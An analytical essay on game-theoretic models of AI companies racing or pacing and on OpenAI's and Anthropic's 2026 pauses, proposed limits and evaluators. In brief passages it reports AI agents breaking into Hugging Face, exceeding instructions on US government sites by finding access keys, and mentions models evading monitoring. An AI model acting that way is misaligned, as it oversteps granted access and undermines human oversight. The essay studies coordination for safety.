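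Letting companies remember past behaviour does not rescue permanent pacing below the lower cutoff. A company that starts level and races forever gets at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does, so it will not accept a pace that is worth less. But temporary restraint is harder to rule out. Fudenberg and Koh prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is an endless race if the effective hazard is below the cutoff and

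r + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

The right side is 5 in the example. The left side is at most 3.5, because r is 3 and the effective hazard is below 0.5, so the proof does not apply.

Companies that can base their choices on past behavior have a simpler way to sustain pacing. Each paces as long as both always have, and races forever once either one races. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this threat is credible, because a company's best response to a racing rival is to race. The arrangement then works whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing.

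### How long a model can stay hidden

So far, each company in the pacing model sees the other's progress immediately, but real developers often train and use new models before announcing them. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each advance stays hidden for a fixed time and brings profit and danger only when the company deploys it. A company can then race secretly for that long before its rival notices. By then the rival cannot close the gap, since neither company can exceed the maximum speed.

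The longest hidden period compatible with pacing is the one at which the profit from such a lead just equals the value of continuing to pace. For the fast-growing companies in the last example, and a constant hazard above the safety level, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest hidden period |
|---|---|
| Below 0.047 | None; pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.06 | 9 months |
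| 0.10 | 2.6 years |
| 0.20 | 6.8 years |
| 0.35 or more | No limit |

The more dangerous the race, the longer the lag in detecting cheating can be while pacing remains an equilibrium, because a developer that cheats also faces the danger of the race it starts. The proofs here use Nash equilibrium, a looser standard than subgame perfection. By that standard, an endless race is also an equilibrium at every lag, so short lags make pacing possible but don't guarantee it.

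Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the detection lag by letting outside evaluators track their internal models, as the testing organisation METR has done. In this model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. The earlier warning about faster detection applied to companies that doubted whether their rivals would ever stop, and the companies in this model have no such doubts.

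The extension also assumes that a hidden model is harmless, which is hard to accept because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased. If hidden models are dangerous, a secret race puts the company that cheats at risk sooner, which makes cheating less attractive, but it also endangers the company that keeps to the agreement.

### Two companies, a known danger and no motive but profit

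Both papers model two companies, but at least half a dozen develop leading AI models. If companies can observe each other instantly and have no doubts about each other, the number makes little difference. Each company that stops knows that the others will see it and stop in turn, including the last one, which prefers to stop once the rest have. Doubt is more of a problem in a larger group. If a company thinks each of five rivals is independently 80% likely to stop, the chance that all five will is only 33%, and the danger remains if even one carries on.

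The companies in the model also agree on how dangerous the technology is, whereas real developers disagree. In the example with α = 0.5, a company that estimated the hazard at 0.4 would keep developing even if its rival had stopped. To the rival, it would look exactly like a company that never stops. A developer that is merely more optimistic could therefore have the same effect on others as the type that never stops, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as irrational.

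The results in *Racing to Ruin* depend heavily on the assumption that danger ends when development stops. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that the hazard stays at its peak after everyone has stopped. Stopping then prevents only a further rise in the hazard, so companies have less reason to do it. In the market-share example, with a discount rate of 0.1, avoiding that rise is never worth as much as the profit from pulling ahead of an equally advanced rival. The limit of 3.5 disappears, and the race has no bound even when companies observe each other instantly.

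In both models, the companies care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else. A developer's managers might also care about their own lives, which would make pacing easier, or about being first for its own sake, which would make it harder.

### The objection that the game ends

Some critics argue that no pause before superintelligence could hold. Rivals usually cooperate because if they cheat now, they lose the benefits of cooperating later. But if the first to build superintelligence gained permanent control, no one could punish it afterward. A secret project could reach that point before anyone noticed, and since each side can foresee this, each would cheat now.

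Fudenberg and Koh's models only partly predict what two AI developers would do if both would rather stop. They show that a company may want to stop simply because its rival has, so restraint does not always depend on future punishment. But the leader in their models only earns more and never wins outright.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which a secret advance is decisive unless the other side discovers it in time. In its example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time, because the two then race. Successful cheating gains a country 0.7 over keeping to the pause, and discovery lowers its payoff by 2.2, so a 32% chance of discovery (0.7/2.2) is enough to deter it.

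The two countries would agree to pay for that much monitoring. But if a country cheated anyway, it would succeed about two times in three. Cutting this to one in ten would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what the countries would pay for in the example.

The time available to detect cheating also shrinks as the pause goes on. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because about four fifths of its progress had come from learning from the leader, which stops when the leader pauses. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that started cheating after a year would need 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need 5.7. In month 18.9 the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and from then on adequate monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause.

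Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start. These dates come from illustrative payoffs, and Gan assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. But in Gan's own simulation of a 36-month pause, a leader overtaken by a cheat still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. On these numbers, a pause can begin, contrary to the critics' claim, but it may not last, as they warn.

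Critics also argue that, because nobody can know how likely a rival is to cheat, each side should choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between what a side gets and what it could have had with hindsight. They conclude that each side should race, but this depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing. In the table of payoffs for Tan's two rivals, a side's regret is at most 15 if it holds back but can reach 70 if it tries to deploy, so the same rule favours holding back.

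### Whether the laggard should pause first

Another proposal is that the developer in second place should pause first. If it is sure to lose the race, it may as well lose to a rival that has had time to make its AI safe. Once the trailing developer has stopped and proved it, the leader can slow down too. The proposal's author has since largely abandoned it, partly because a short pause might not be enough to solve the safety problem.

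*Racing to Ruin* supports the proposal when a small lead brings a large share of the market. Fudenberg and Koh compute an equilibrium in which one company chooses its stopping date first, knowing how the other will respond. In the market-share example, both companies continue to the limit of 3.5. If taking customers from an equally advanced rival raised profits at a rate of about 0.9 or more, instead of 0.5, one company would stop early and the other would also stop before the limit. A leader that already has most of the market gains little by going further, so its rival can shorten the race by conceding early.

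In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader slows down while the laggard races to catch up. The danger depends only on the leader's capability, so a pause by the laggard does not by itself make anyone safer. It also makes the leader wait longer before the two can pace together, which gives the leader more reason to race.

Gan's simulations also suggest that for short pauses, the leader's pause matters more than the laggard's. If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%. The laggard's cooperation matters more for longer pauses, because a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead. A 24-month pause by both lowers the probability to 7%.

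All these figures assume that the danger ends when either country reaches the final milestone. If the trailing country instead continues until it gets there too, the probability after a 24-month joint pause is 79%, because that country would finish its programme having done less safety research.

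## The 2026 standoff over slowing AI development

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models would slow down if they could count on their rivals to do the same. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI developers said much the same about their own companies. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had each temporarily held back some of its work and proposed limits for the whole industry, but they had not agreed on what to limit or who would check compliance.

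### From an open letter to a joint request

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

By 2026 some heads of AI companies were saying that they would slow down if others acted too. In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the same meeting that he would like AI to advance more slowly. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the pace would be a matter between him and Hassabis, and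 he was confident they could work it out. Such offers carry no risk for the companies making them, because they do not commit any company to slowing down alone.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, stated that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone at once. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement helped to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge can matter in a coordination game.

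### September: a plan and a pause

OpenAI had already paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety rules. He considered the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly to be that people will need them to defend against other AI systems.

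Days later, at a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause alongside rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach.

On 12 September Amodei published a longer plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable AI agents could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers.

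He thought the 2023 letter had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models could, and he believed that an extra year or two of work on them would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
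- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. They had, for example, found keys that gave access to Education Department data, although they collected only public information. Hours later OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

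Three days later, OpenAI postponed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and had become more persistent in completing tasks, a trait OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that Altman had by then joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown.

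### November: two proposals for a limit

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a common measure of progress that developers could use to set shared limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from a very large collection of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns through rewards to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

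Developers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. If a model gave probability p to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over many pieces. A lower loss means better prediction.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities for the right piece of text of 37%, 40%, 47% and about 50%. Differences that look tiny on this scale separate very different models, so a limit would have to be precise.

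Under the proposal, all laboratories would adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

On 30 November, Amodei and Altman both published essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that a law on the most advanced AI should require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also announced two steps Anthropic was taking on its own.

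Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

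A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with a limit that could rise as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason: even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Amodei's wait gives people time between one model and the next, whereas the OpenAI limit would stop models from passing a certain level until people were ready.

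On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures, and argued that loss has serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit.

### What each company gave up

| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it gave up or held back | For how long |
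|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | One kind of training, for models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Sole control over what outsiders learn about its work | Ongoing |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training of its strongest models | Until it had more safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| 22 November | OpenAI | Secrecy about its loss figures | Permanently |
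| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new leading model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |
| 4 December | Anthropic | Secrecy about its loss figures | Permanently |

Anthropic directly matched one of these concessions by publishing its loss figures twelve days after OpenAI did. Neither company made its training pause depend on the other's, and each gave its own reasons for pausing. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither of OpenAI's November essays provides for outside checks.

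The competitive harm from the pauses is hard to establish. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", but by 18 November OpenAI was selling a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was also short of computers, and earlier in September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to preserve capacity. A pause in training can free computers to serve customers, so the shortage may have made pausing less harmful to OpenAI, though this does not show that OpenAI paused for that reason.

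Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. According to *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though other news may have moved them.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe course was to stop. After the second essay he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a critical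 level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Both figures are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

Rivals also learn little about a company's intentions from a short delay, because a company that meant to race might also stop for six weeks to protect its models from theft. OpenAI's pause followed incidents that the company would have had to deal with anyway. Anthropic's delay, which followed no incident, is somewhat better evidence of restraint. The release of the loss figures may be the best evidence, because it helps rivals and nobody can reverse it. Pachocki acknowledged that the release gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

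### Written promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards that a model needed at each level of dangerous ability. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models until they were, regardless of what its rivals did. The policy allowed some exceptions, and a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same level without equivalent protection, much like the clause about rivals in OpenAI's framework.

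Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic would now delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

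In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a pause by the laggard alone makes nobody safer, which gives the new condition some support. But the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and measure their models differently, so each could honestly believe that another was ahead. No company would then consider itself bound by a promise that applies only to the leader.

OpenAI's promises have also depended on other developers. Its 2018 charter said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. That leaves open who decides when such a period has begun.

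### What rivals can see

A company can see when a rival releases a model, but it usually cannot see what the rival is training. Anthropic's delay began in November, and Amodei announced it on November 30. If he had said nothing, OpenAI might not have noticed until the next Claude model was late, and could not have told whether the cause was safety or a technical problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this kind of lag in detection can keep both companies racing.

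Embedded evaluators could shorten the standoff. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks to work alongside the staff. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic already publishes safety reports hundreds of pages long, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

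How much an evaluator can reassure a company's rivals depends on what the evaluator may say in public. A statement that the company has not trained a larger model since November reveals no technical secrets, and it would be enough to support a pause if the evaluators could see all of the company's computers. An evaluator who must keep everything confidential might still make the company safer, but would not reassure its rivals.

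If only Anthropic has evaluators, OpenAI can learn whether Anthropic is keeping its word, but Anthropic must still rely on what OpenAI chooses to announce. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every leading developer. According to his second essay, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the US government and AI companies, also advocates similar steps.

### Why the yardstick matters

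A limit on AI works like an agreed date for stopping, except that developers reach it by making progress instead of by waiting, so they need to agree on how to measure progress. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three problems with using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details.

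Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on an index of overall ability that Anthropic calculates, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Developers could also easily get around the limit by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. If a rule restricted only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

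Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit on loss would bring about as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov cautions that it may not hold, particularly if a limit left companies with no way to improve their models except at a fixed loss. They might then improve faster than the estimate suggests.

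Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so OpenAI's 0.76 and Anthropic's 0.76 would not mean the same thing. Models also divide text into pieces of different lengths. If one model has a loss of 1.0 per piece and its pieces average four characters, while another has a loss of 0.8 and its pieces average three, the first loses 0.25 per character and the second 0.27. The first model is the better predictor, even though its published loss is higher. An outside body could avoid both problems by testing every model on the same hidden text and reporting the loss per character.

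Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes several of the same weaknesses but still considers the figures highly useful. It argues that the trend within each company is what matters at first. According to OpenAI's figures, pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and has improved very quickly since. Most of the progress in between came from the later stage of training. A limit on loss set in 2023 would therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, but it might constrain the company now.

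Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that worry him, but harder to reduce to one number that a rival could check.

### Which game the companies are playing

The standoff only partly resembles a war of attrition. A company that slows down alone loses ground, and each would prefer the other to go first. But when BSB gave way, Sky had no reason to do the same, whereas Anthropic answered OpenAI's loss figures by publishing its own. Holding out also brings AI developers new products and revenue, while Sky and BSB lost money every week.

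The Davos remarks and the July statement describe a coordination problem, but they are weak evidence that one exists, because a company that secretly preferred to race would say the same. The companies say they want a slower race, not a complete stop. Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", and Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to go on building smarter AI.

Since November the dispute has been mainly about terms, namely whether to set a ceiling or a waiting period, whether to use loss or several measures, and whether to rely on outside inspectors or the companies' own reports. This is closer to the bargaining over who would pay for ending an inflation. Suppose that a common limit is worth 6 to the company whose terms prevail and 4 to the other, and that each company loses 0.2 in added risk for each month without a limit. By the same rule as for Sky and BSB,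 each company gives way at a rate of 0.2 ÷ (6 − 4), or 10% a month. The dispute then lasts five months on average, and the two companies together lose an average of 2, which equals the advantage they were arguing over.

If most of the added risk falls on the public, so that each company bears only 0.02 a month, each gives way at 1% a month and the dispute lasts fifty months on average. The companies still lose only 2 between them, but the public is exposed for ten times as long. Both companies can therefore sincerely want a limit and still delay it for a very long time. A compromise that gave each company 5 would end the dispute at once, and Kaplan's suggestion to use loss alongside other measures could be a step towards one.

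Terms can also favour one side. Making every company wait 90 days after each new model keeps the order of the race much the same, while making them all stop at the same ceiling lets those behind catch up. The leader therefore has more to gain from waiting periods, and its rivals have more to gain from ceilings. Neither Amodei nor Altman presents his proposal this way, and the essays do not show that either chose it for that reason.

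### Whom a common rule would protect

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors, a practice called regulatory capture. Rules can have that effect, since audits and resident evaluators would burden a small company more than they would burden Anthropic.

Other parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the accusation well. The waiting period would apply to companies that train models at the frontier, so it would mostly burden the largest ones. A company seeking protection would also want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) approves of both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing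 the Frontier Essay*. An actual bill would be the fairest test of capture, since a company may lobby for a law less generous than the one its essay describes.

### China, antitrust law and the president

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Six legal waits of 60 to 90 days could use up all of it, unless Chinese developers slowed down too or export controls on chips held them back. Amodei accepts the need for restraint on both sides, but argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

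Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, starts from the same lead but concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. They would resume only if China was determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This plan works only if China can see the pause and believes that it will last. A six-week delay by an American company is unlikely to persuade a foreign government of that.

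American competition law makes agreement harder even between companies that want it. It generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise to hold back better products could count as such an agreement, whatever its purpose. Amodei writes in his first essay that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Under Pachocki's plan, each laboratory would adopt the limits individually, which may reduce the legal risk. But the laboratories would lose the main advantage of a formal agreement, which is knowing that the others are bound.

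A government could remove both obstacles by imposing the limits, but President Trump has said he does not want to. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and intended to stay ahead. The same week, he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, and the two countries are to have a hotline for reporting incidents. The White House accord also commits the companies to establishing safety standards and best practices, and Altman has said a discussion about perplexity could further its goals.
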